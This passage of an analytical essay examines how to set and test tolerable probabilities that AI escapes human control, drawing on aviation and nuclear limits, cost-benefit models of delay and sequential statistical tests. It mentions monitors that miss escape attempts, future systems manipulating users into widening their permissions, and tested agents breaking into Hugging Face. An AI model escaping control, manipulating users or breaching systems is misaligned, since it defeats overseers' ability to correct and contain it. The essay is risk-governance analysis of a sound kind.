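In the invented calculation in the first section, monitors that missed 2% of escape attempts kept the risk at 0.1%. Switching them off raises the risk fiftyfold, to 5%, although the AI system itself is unchanged.

Stix and colleagues divide these outside conditions into a system's deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The deployment context is what people use the system for and the surroundings in which it works. Affordances are its resources and opportunities for affecting the world, and permissions are its authority to use them. For example, an office agent might have access to an email account (an affordance) and permission to draft messages but not to send them. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen all of these conditions over time, and say future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into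 widening them further. A probability that holds for the launch configuration may therefore be out of date within months.

Raman and colleagues recommend that some thresholds ignore safeguards, because as of their February 2025 report users could get around or remove nearly all of them. Aguirre suggests assessors assume that people will strip any removable protection from a widely available model, and that closed models will spread unless the developer can give very high assurance of their security. This approach makes an assessment more robust but also more pessimistic, since it gives a developer no credit for monitoring that works. It is sensible to report the probability both with and without safeguards, so that readers can see how much it depends on them working.

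The rule applies before training, when the system has no deployment context yet. Aguirre thinks it is dangerous to assume that training is safe and leave the rest for later, because once a developer has spent heavily on a system, there will be enormous pressure to use it, and somebody may leak or steal it. The probability for a training decision therefore has to account for what people will probably do with the trained system.

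A complete statement would then give, for example, the probability that, within ten years of the start of training, some copy of this system or a successor built from it acts against the wishes of its operators and governments, and that they still cannot stop it 30 days after detecting this. It would assume the listed safeguards and the planned release. This wording is clumsy, but two assessors who gave different probabilities would be estimating the same event. Premise 1 can therefore be met for seizure, but for gradual ceding it can be met only if people first agree on a test, and any test they choose will look somewhat arbitrary.

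### Proposed bounds and the reasons for them

In 2025 Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, suggested a ceiling on the risk of destroying civilisation. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, she told a podcast that she would expect the world to agree that "whole number percentage risks" of this are not worth imposing to get the benefits of AI sooner. She appeals to what most people would accept, which suits a risk that everyone would bear. A survey could test whether people do agree.

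Barnes's word "sooner" means she is comparing a quick route to the benefits with a slower one, and someone who thought the choice was between now and never might tolerate more risk. Her remark rules out a bound of 1% or higher but does not help anyone choose between 0.5% and one in a billion. As reported, it also doesn't specify a period. A 1% risk taken once is much smaller than a 1% risk every six months, which would probably lead to losing control within a lifetime.

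At the strict end, commentators attribute a bound of one in 100 million per year to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If the event is extinction, this amounts to an expected 80 deaths a year in a population of eight billion. Many ordinary technologies kill more people than that, which is one way to defend the figure. The same figure would be stricter if it applied to every loss of control, including those that people survive, and it would then need a different defence.

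Other proposals describe how to set a number but don't give one. Raman and colleagues offer a template in which the threshold is AI that carries out research by itself and speeds up AI development by y%, with a corresponding z% increase in the likelihood of losing control. Regulators and developers would choose y and z. They would also have to say whether z% is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the likelihood starts at one in a million, a relative increase of 50% makes it 1.5 in a million, while an increase of 50 percentage points makes it about 50%.

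Raman and colleagues say an assessor can add a margin of safety by comparing the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval rather than with the average estimate. Suppose the threshold is 0.1% and the assessor estimates 0.05%, with an interval from 0.01% to 0.4%. The upper end exceeds the threshold even though the average is below it. When the interval overlaps the threshold, they advise gathering a larger sample before deciding. They also propose setting the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, which leaves some margin before a severe one.

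Barnes weighs the risk against the benefit of getting AI sooner, while Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. This second position is less firm than it sounds, because someone still has to decide what probability makes a risk intolerable, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without some idea of what people would give up by stopping.

Raman and colleagues summarise two further rules from Koessler and colleagues' 2024 work on risk thresholds. A threshold should be stricter if it applies to a shorter period, because a risk of 1% per decade is roughly 0.1% per year. It should also be stricter if the assessors have considered fewer scenarios. If they have modelled two of perhaps ten ways to lose control, the risk from those two should take up only part of the total allowed. Both rules follow from adding up risks, but neither determines how much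 total risk to allow.

Aguirre wants AI systems that act on their own to have guarantees, modeled on those in safety-critical engineering. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that number. Developers of the most capable permitted systems would have to show that the risk of major harm is below "authorized levels", which national authorities would presumably set. He does not propose a level. His main text and his detailed table differ considerably on what developers must show before training. The main text calls for quantitative guarantees before development, but the table requires only an approved safety and security plan before training, and the bound on risk before deployment.

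He thinks the ideal number of failures is zero, and he hopes that developers might get close by mathematically proving certain properties of a program, such as that a human can shut it down, though he admits this is very ambitious. The precise figures in his proposal concern computation. He would prohibit training with more than 10²⁷ operations, or running a model at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until countries agreed to lift the cap. He prefers these limits as a backstop because an inspector can check them.

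### What regulators ask of reactors and aircraft

To support a numerical standard, Engels and colleagues state that the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour and nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per year. "Requires" is probably too strong, because the sources they cite concern goals, which regulators aim for but which do not by themselves ground an aircraft. The aircraft source is a progress report on the Federal Aviation Administration's priority goals, and the reactor source is a staff paper that proposes changes to a policy statement on safety goals.

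The aircraft figure also cannot be the standard for airliners. An airline industry that flew 20 million hours a year at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would have 200 fatal accidents a year. The figure is closer to the agency's goal of roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours for general aviation, which includes private flying and excludes the airlines.

Certification guidance for large airliners limits the average probability of each type of failure that would be catastrophic to about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This is ten thousand times lower than 10⁻⁵, but the higher figure covers fatal accidents from all causes, while this one covers a single type of failure. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷. They then assumed that an aircraft has about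 a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the 10⁻⁷ among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each.

The nuclear figure covers another kind of event, core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to fail. This may ruin the reactor without harming anyone outside, because the containment building is designed to hold in the radioactive material. A country with a hundred reactors that each just met the goal should expect core damage about once a century.

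To compare these limits, one can apply each of them to a single AI system that runs without a break.

| Limit | What it covers | Chance per year | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | Fatal accidents, probably in general aviation | 8.4% | Almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ per year | Damage to the core of one reactor | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | One type of catastrophic failure in an airliner | 0.0009% | 0.09% |
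| 10⁻⁸ per year | The AI bound attributed to Russell | 0.000001% | 0.0001% |

A small hourly probability is not necessarily safe, because the risk accumulates. If a system runs continuously, a chance of one in 100,000 per hour adds up to more than Barnes's ceiling in less than two months.

### From accidents that end to one that does not

An airliner crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground. Investigators then examine the wreckage, and the manufacturer changes the design. Regulators can compare a limit on the rate of such accidents with the accident record and adjust it, and the aviation figure started from that record. Nobody can derive a tolerable rate of permanent, worldwide loss of control in this way, because there is no record of such events, and if one occurred, nobody would be able to use it to set or adjust a limit.

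One could try to apply the limits to AI by adjusting for the number of deaths. Suppose an airliner carries 200 people, flies 3,000 hours a year, and has a 10⁻⁷ chance per hour of crashing because of its systems. That comes to 0.06 expected deaths a year. An accident that would kill eight billion people stays below that figure only if its probability is less than about 7.5 in a trillion per year. A fleet of 10,000 such aircraft causes 600 expected deaths a year, which raises the bound to 7.5 in 100 million per year. The bound therefore changes by a factor of 10,000 depending on whether an AI system resembles one aircraft or the whole industry. The bound attributed to Russell lies between these two values.

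The fleet is probably the better comparison, since a society decides how much risk to accept from aviation as a whole. But passengers choose to fly, and most people have had no say in whether anyone builds superintelligence, which is a reason to set the bound lower. Another reason is that extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. A count of present deaths leaves out that loss, but it matters when deriving a bound from how bad each error would be.

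The regulators' method carries over to loss of control of AI. They name the event, state the exposure in hours or years, require lower probabilities for worse outcomes, and divide the total allowed probability among the ways of failing. Their numerical limits are for accidents that a society can survive many times, so for an irreversible event they are at best upper limits on the probability a society should accept.

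A much lower bound is harder to work with because the developer must be able to show that it has met the bound, and a few dozen oversight games cannot even distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. Adopting a bound of one in 100 million per year today would in practice require developers to stop. Aguirre would accept that for superintelligence, which he wants governments to prohibit anyway. A developer that hopes to continue under a numerical rule has to defend a looser bound to the people who would share the risk, or find a kind of evidence that can establish much lower probabilities.

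## The costs of a wrong go and a wrong stop

A developer can try to derive the bound from how bad each error would be. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has begun to open for a ship. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse because dying is so much worse than arriving late. Putting a number on how much worse it is gives a bound on the acceptable risk.

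### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, in the sense that people will lose control if the developer continues. Let C_go be the cost of a false go and C_stop the cost of a false stop, each measured against the correct decision. Continuing then has an expected cost of p × C_go, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_stop. Continuing is better only if p × C_go is less than (1 − p) × C_stop, which rearranges to

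p < C_stop / (C_stop + C_go)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If the errors are equally bad, it is 50%. If a false go is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, it is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A taxi passenger with 40 years to live has about 4.2 million five-minute periods left, so a passenger who cared only about time should accept a risk of at most about one in 4.2 million. The driver's 1% is roughly 42,000 times that limit.

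The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of costs that a proposed bound implies. Barnes's ceiling of 1% implies that destroying civilisation is at least 99 times as bad as getting the benefits of AI later. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development over an extinction risk below 2%, which implies a ratio of 49. A ratio that low is easier to understand if halting means never building advanced AI, because Aaronson hopes that AI will save people from other threats to their survival.

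### The burden of proof

People who agree on the costs may still disagree about p. A statistical test deals with this by treating one claim, the null hypothesis, as the default. The tester rejects it only when the data would be very unlikely if it were true, and sets in advance the acceptable risk of rejecting it wrongly. Failing to reject it when it is false is harder to limit, because the rate of that error depends on how much data the tester can collect. The null hypothesis should therefore be the claim that would be worse to reject by mistake. If a false go is worse than a false stop, the null hypothesis should be that the system is unsafe.

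The choice of null hypothesis matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose an unsafe system would fail 5% of trials, and a developer runs 20 trials without a failure. If the null hypothesis is "safe", the results give no reason to reject it, and the developer continues. If it is "unsafe", the developer cannot reject it, because an unsafe system would pass all 20 trials 36% of the time.

Regulators of medicines already put the burden of proof on the developer. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, model the process with the null hypothesis that a product fails the regulator's standard, and cap the probability of approving one that does. They worry that because proof is expensive, a company that is unsure of its product may abandon it before the trials, and society may lose a useful drug. They propose that the company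 run its trials in stages and that the regulator repay part of the cost if the drug succeeds. In simulations with data on antibiotics, this raised the benefit to society by more than 35% over standard trials. The simulations did not involve AI, but the approach is relevant because it reduces false stops by paying for evidence, without lowering the standard of proof.

Häggström would place the same burden of proof on AI developers, who in his view should show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* places it on the people who warn of catastrophe. It argues that an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability, and that most people cannot check claims about the most advanced systems for themselves. Both points are right, but severity can lower the maximum acceptable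 probability without making the outcome more likely, and the break-even formula treats these two quantities separately. A claim that a new kind of system has less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping control is also extraordinary, and the developer is better placed than anyone to support it. In the article's own example, the physicists of the Manhattan Project investigated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before they tested one, without waiting for someone else to prove the danger.

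A more practical objection is that a developer might never meet the burden of proof. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks that a law allowing development only once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that regulators could find it hard to specify sensible criteria precisely enough. If no test could ever reject the hypothesis that a system is unsafe, the rule would amount to a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one.

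### From test errors to the remaining risk

Capping a test's error rate at 5% does not cap the risk at 5%. Let α be the share of unsafe systems that pass the test (its false-go rate), s the share of safe systems that pass, and π the probability, before the test, that the system is unsafe. Then

P(unsafe | pass) = πα / (πα + (1 − π)s)

Suppose π is 10%, s is 80% and α is 5%. Of 1,000 systems, 100 are unsafe and 5 of those pass, while 900 are safe and 720 of those pass. A system that passes has a 5 in 725 chance of being unsafe, or about 0.7%. This is below the original 10% but about seven times the bound for a cost ratio of 1,000.

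| Acceptable risk after a pass | Highest acceptable false-go rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.72% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% |

These rates assume that safe systems still pass 80% of the time, but a stricter test will usually fail more of them. If only 20% passed, the false-go rate would have to be about 0.02% to bring the remaining risk to 0.01%.

The prior probability matters just as much. After a pass on the original test, someone who began with even odds would still estimate the risk at 5.9%, while someone who began at 1% would estimate it at 0.06%. Under a bound of 0.1%, the first person would stop and the second would continue.

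The rule in the example may also be hard to defend in public. Of the 275 systems that fail, 180 are safe, so about two in three stops are false. Each stop is still the right decision on the evidence, because a system that fails has a 35% chance of being unsafe. But people who later learn that most of the stops were unnecessary may lose patience with the rule. Bostrom similarly argues that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause when it would help.

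### What waiting is worth

The break-even formula treats stopping as final, but a developer that stops can start again later and cannot undo a permanent loss of control. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed why this difference matters even to someone who is not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of natural land. If better information about the land's value may arrive later, developing it now gives up the chance to use that information, and that loss counts against developing it. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

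Suppose stopping a safe system for good costs 1 unit, a false go costs 1,000, and p is 0.05%, half the break-even probability. Continuing has an expected cost of 0.5, compared with almost 1 for stopping, so the simple rule favours continuing. But if the developer can wait three months at a cost of 0.1 and learn for certain whether the system is safe, waiting is the best choice. If the wait would expose only half of all unsafe systems, its expected cost is 0.35, which is still better than continuing at once. If the developer would learn nothing and repair nothing, the expected cost of waiting is 0.6, so continuing at once is better. A probability below the break-even point is not enough to justify continuing when a short, informative delay is available.

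The same reasoning applies to whole technologies. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) cites a result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that adopting a technology later can be best when it has large benefits and partly irreversible costs. Christiano extends the argument to the ability to stop. As his host Rob Wiblin summarizes his view, developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake hard later.

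Stopping cannot be fully reversed either. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent, and that AI could advance explosively after a pause if chips and algorithms kept improving during it. The deaths of people waiting for better medicine are also irreversible.

### The price of delay in lives

Bostrom's paper centres on that last cost. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is the life expectancy of someone whose risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once. A wrong go therefore loses 40 years of life per person and a wrong stop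 loses 1,360, so the break-even probability of the launch going wrong is 1,360/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even probability would be 33%.

The 97% bound compares launching now with never launching. Suppose instead, with the same life expectancies, that waiting a year would reveal whether the system was safe, and that people would abandon it if it was not. The bound then falls to about 46%. If engineers could also use that year to make any unsafe system safe, the bound falls to 2.4%, roughly the share of people who die in a year in the model. Even this is probably too high, because the model's constant death rate implies about 200 million deaths a year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year. Using the lower number gives about 0.8%.

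Bostrom's fuller models do allow for progress in safety. In one, the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this is negative. Putting t* back into the expression for risk gives a limit: people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table combines that limit with the waiting times in the paper's online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

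| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Best wait if it starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The acceptable risk varies by a factor of almost 100 depending on how fast safety research reduces the danger, a rate that is no easier to estimate than the danger itself. It also depends on how much people value the distant future. If they discount future years of life by 3% a year, the acceptable risk with no safety progress drops from 97% to about 44%.

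Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once engineers can study a finished system, so he favours building one quickly and then pausing before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. This gives a developer a reason to go ahead with training its next system. But in his model, the whole risk of catastrophe comes at launch. If people could lose control of a system during training or internal testing, the pause would come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

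Bostrom also models a developer that does not know how dangerous its system is and can test it repeatedly. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then a policy that responds to each test result. Compared with having no tests, the policy lengthened the average wait in four of eight scenarios and shortened it in the other four. In one, the average wait doubled from 1.5 to 3 years and the average risk at launch fell from 15.1% to 11.5%. The gains in expected utility were small, at most 3.6%, which he attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive.

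### The price of delay in growth

Jones, an economist at Stanford, first models an advanced AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but adds a probability δ of human extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. If δ is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so they should shut it down immediately. Jones made up both values of δ to illustrate the trade-off.

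How long people should keep using the AI at a δ of 1% depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer, which economists describe with a parameter, γ. When γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a total extinction risk of 33%. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

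In a second model, people take the whole risk at once when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for each of several possible benefits.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same growth, and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
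| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because wealth can make people only so much better off. The model puts no such limit on the benefit of longer lives, which also offset the danger of extinction directly, since both change people's chances of being alive. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on AI bringing medical advances that people could not get more safely another way.

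Other models also give high limits. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision makers should accept even higher risks. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses, and said the corrected code showed that pauses are optimal in some cases.

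Jones writes that it may be best to delay while safety work can still lower the risk, and that calculations like his apply once the risk can go no lower. His figures are therefore limits for a final choice between taking the remaining risk and giving up the technology. They do not justify taking a 5% risk this year if a year's work could reduce it to 1%.

### Whose losses count

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and the catastrophe in his models is extinction. If people lost control of AI and survived, his models would include no loss unless their lives became shorter or worse. Christiano, however, regards a takeover as the end of human self-determination even if nobody dies. Someone who shares his view has to add that loss to every wrong go, including those that people survive, and will arrive at a stricter limit on the probability of losing control.

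In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for ignoring future generations, people's actual preferences and their consent. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but this is a fair challenge to a calculation made on those people's behalf. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but he would not give every person a veto, because that would prohibit any project on this scale. Bostrom states that he has left future generations for later work and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. That answers the charge that he overlooked future generations, but it also means that nobody should quote his 97% as an acceptable risk.

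Including future generations creates a different problem. If extinction is infinitely bad, C_go is infinite and the break-even probability is zero, so no benefit could justify any risk. Homeland Security News Wire objects that once extinction is on one side of the calculation, almost any loss on the other side looks tolerable. Häggström partly shares this concern, although he wants developers to stop. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Counting 10¹⁶ possible future people raises that to 10 billion. With larger population estimates, even a one-in-10³⁰ chance amounts to trillions of expected deaths, and he observes that anyone who took such calculations literally could not cross a street.

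Infinite benefits cause the same problem in the other direction. In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less and AI would make consumption infinite, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. If people give the distant future full weight and AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls to zero. These results come from the infinities more than from AI, and a developer can avoid them by using and publishing finite costs. Even a very long future gives a usable figure. If humanity could otherwise expect a billion more years, all equally good, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of what extinction would, so the bound on the risk taken to avoid that delay would be one in a billion. Someone who finds this too strict can dispute the billion years or the equal weighting without disputing the formula.

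### When a rival carries on

A developer may also object that its own decision hardly matters, because others will build the system anyway. One way a pause could backfire, according to Bostrom, is that work moves to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. If so, the figure to compare with the bound is the increase in risk from continuing, as in the earlier example of 5% and 5.1%, and this figure can be negative.

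Suppose a careful developer puts the chance of losing control at 2% if it builds the next system first, and at 4% if a rival does. If the developer stops, the rival goes ahead with probability w, so the risk is 4% × w. Stopping reduces the risk only if w is below 50%. If the rival is almost certain to go ahead, the developer lowers the risk for everyone by continuing, even though the risk from its own system is far above a bound of 0.1%.

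The logic is sound, but the developer has to supply all three numbers and has an interest in each. Häggström recounts how mutual distrust shaped the industry, with OpenAI's founders distrusting DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusting OpenAI. If two companies each believe that they would run a 2% risk and the other 4%, at most one of them is right, yet both will continue. Suppose the true risk is 3% whichever company builds the system. Each would then be right that stopping alone changes nothing, but if both stopped, they would remove the 3% risk. Häggström compares continuing to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, and insists that explaining such behaviour does not excuse it.

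The objection is also weaker for the company in the lead. Bostrom considers a leader that uses its lead to take extra precautions. He sees fewer dangers in this than in a government moratorium because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Until then, w is close to zero. But he puts current leads at only a few months, so this would allow a short stop at most. For longer stops, he suggests that American and Chinese projects at about the same stage could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. A developer could include both possibilities in its rule by promising to stop above the bound for as long as its lead lasts, and for longer if its rivals verifiably do the same.

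## Sequential tests for a training programme

The limits on the false-go rate in the previous section assume that a test has its intended error rate. That rate may not hold if the tester watches the results arrive and chooses when to stop testing. A developer with many checkpoints will be tempted to do this, because it sees each result as soon as it arrives and would usually like to continue training. Statisticians designed sequential tests for this situation.

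### Why repeated looks spoil an ordinary test

An ordinary test gives a p-value, which is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. If a tester fixes the number of trials in advance and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, they will reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. When the null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, each such error is a false go, meaning a decision to continue with an unsafe system.

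Now suppose the tester calculates the p-value after every batch of trials and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05. An unsafe system then has many chances to pass, because a lucky result at any check is enough. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies in which the tester looked 100 times at a comparison with no real effect. The unadjusted rule gave a false positive in 37.6% of them.

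A tester who can keep adding data and retesting indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no real effect. The statistician Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) shows how innocent the practice can look. One psychologist, who later disavowed a famous result about posture and power, recalled that her team ran about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checked the effect along the way. At the time, she wrote, "It seemed like saving money." In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results. AI developers have the same financial reason to check results early, since they have to pay for the computation and skilled labour that trials require.

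### Wald's test

The mathematician Abraham Wald devised a remedy in the 1940s, while working on industrial quality control for the American war effort. His sequential probability ratio test needs two precise hypotheses. Let an unsafe system be one that causes an incident in 1% of trials, and a safe system one that causes an incident in 0.1%. The developer decides what counts as an incident, for example an attempt by an agent to leave its test environment. After every trial, the tester updates the likelihood ratio

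Λ = P(results so far | safe) / P(results so far | unsafe)

This starts at 1. A clean trial multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and an incident multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If α is the false-go rate and β the false-stop rate that the developer will accept, Wald's rule is

go if Λ ≥ (1 − β)/α; stop if Λ ≤ β/(1 − α); otherwise run another trial

With a false-go rate of 0.1% and a false-stop rate of 10%, the upper line is 900 and the lower line is about 0.1001. If there are no incidents, the number of trials needed for a go is

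ln(900) / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 751.7

so the 752nd clean trial ends the test. An incident on the very first trial takes Λ to 0.1, just below the lower line, and the developer stops. An incident on the second trial would leave Λ at 0.1009, and testing would continue. Each incident that doesn't end the test cancels the evidence of about 254 clean trials.

| Incidents so far | Clean trials needed for a go |
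|---|---|
| 0 | 752 |
| 1 | 1,007 |
| 2 | 1,261 |

A second incident before the 255th clean trial ends the test, and this rule catches about 73% of unsafe systems. A safe system has a 47% chance of completing 752 trials without an incident, and most of the others pass later. The lines are approximations, so the true error rates differ from the targets. In this example the true false-go rate is about 0.106%, slightly over the target. The true false-stop rate is only about 4%, because an incident usually moves Λ well past the lower line.

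Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer trials on average, but the test still needs many trials when incidents are rare. If "unsafe" means one incident in a million trials and "safe" means one in ten million, a decision to continue needs about 7.6 million trials without an incident, which would take about two years at 10,000 trials a day.

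The two error rates give no guarantee for a system whose incident rate falls between "safe" and "unsafe", such as one that causes incidents in 0.5% of trials. On average, the evidence drifts towards a go when the incident rate is below about 0.39% and towards a stop when it is above. So a developer has to set the "unsafe" rate at the lowest rate it considers unacceptable, not at a typical rate for a bad system. A go is evidence about how often a certain kind of incident happens in trials. It does not show that the chance of losing control is 0.1%, and the developer needs a separate argument to draw conclusions about that chance from the incident rate.

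### Evidence as money won

Ramdas and colleagues explain a more general method as a betting game. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis before each trial, at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if the null hypothesis were true. She stakes all her money each time, but only on bets that cannot put her into debt. If the null hypothesis is true, she cannot expect to make money, so the more she has, the stronger the evidence against it.

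Her wealth is an example of an e-process. The formal requirement is that, whenever the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of the process is at most 1 at any time the tester might choose to stop. Wald's ratio qualifies. For an unsafe system with a 1% incident rate, the expected result of one bet is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1

The bet is exactly fair. If the true incident rate is 2%, or varies from trial to trial but never falls below 1%, the sceptic loses on average and the guarantee still holds.

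The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. For any e-process E and any number c above zero, if the null hypothesis is true, then

P(E reaches c at any time) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the sceptic had more than one chance in 1,000 of ever reaching 1,000 units. If she quit as soon as she got there, her expected wealth would be more than 1, which the odds rule out. A developer can therefore cap its false-go rate at 0.1% by continuing only once the e-process reaches 1,000. In the example this takes 764 clean trials, 12 more than Wald's 752, but the limit on the error rate is strict rather than approximate.

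They also let the tester check the results after every trial, stop for any reason, and resume months later without weakening the guarantee. Patra and Jha's simulation gave false positives in 2.2% of studies when it used an e-value procedure instead of the p-value, despite the 100 looks at the data. The permitted rate was 5%, so the procedure was stricter than necessary, which usually means more trials or more false stops.

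Ville's inequality holds for every line, so it cannot determine which one is best. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, derive a line from the costs of the two errors. In the symbols of the previous section, the developer should continue when

Λ ≥ (π × C_go) / ((1 − π) × C_stop)

If π, the prior probability that the system is unsafe, is 10% and a false go is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the line is 111, and 521 clean trials are enough to reach it. If π is 50%, the line is 1,000, and reaching it takes 764 clean trials. At either line, the remaining probability that the system is unsafe is about 0.1%, the level at which going ahead and stopping have equal expected harm.

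All these figures depend on knowing how likely each result is under the null hypothesis. In the example this is easy, because the developer defined "unsafe" by an incident rate. It is harder when the evidence is a score, such as a monitor's rating of each step in an agent's work, because the tester must learn from past runs how the scores of good and bad runs differ. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes an e-process for such scores. When the tester estimates the score patterns from a calibration sample, the exact guarantee weakens to one that holds with high probability over such samples.

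### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have for decades checked trial data at planned points, so that they can end a trial early if the drug clearly works, clearly does harm, or has no realistic chance of showing a benefit. If they checked five times at evenly spaced points and used a p-value threshold of 0.05 each time, they would wrongly declare a drug with no effect to be effective or harmful about 14% of the time.

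In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that are very strict at first and relax as the trial goes on. For five evenly spaced looks and an overall error rate of 5%, the boundaries are roughly as follows.

| Look | Stop if the p-value is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.041 |

Early results that look good by chance almost never cross the first boundary, and the last boundary is so close to 0.05 that researchers lose little by having checked the data early. A developer could set boundaries the same way for a go decision, requiring overwhelming evidence to end a planned series of tests early but only ordinary evidence at its end. It should not set them this way for a stop decision. Trial designers often accept weaker evidence to end a trial for harm than for benefit, for much the same reason that a false go is worse than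 a false stop.

Many large clinical trials also keep the unblinded results from people who want a particular answer. An independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians reviews the results, which the company and its investigators do not see, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The board treats the boundaries as a guide and also weighs side effects and news from other studies. The company usually makes the formal decision. An independent board would be the easiest part of this precedent for a training programme to copy, since it needs access to the data but no new statistics.

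Trial designers have also found ways to change a test halfway through. Brannath and Fischer (2026) describe the basic two-stage method in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*. Researchers begin with a permitted error rate, such as 5%. A formula then uses the first-stage data to set the permitted error rate for the second stage, perhaps 20% after a promising start and 1% after a poor one. If the drug is useless, these second-stage rates must average at most 5%. Researchers can redesign the second stage as they like, provided they stay within its permitted error rate. Brannath and Fischer show that every such design is mathematically equivalent to a test with e-values. They also note that trial designers try to use up the whole permitted error rate, whereas users of e-values often leave some unused to keep the option of continuing later.

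### Audits with freely chosen cases

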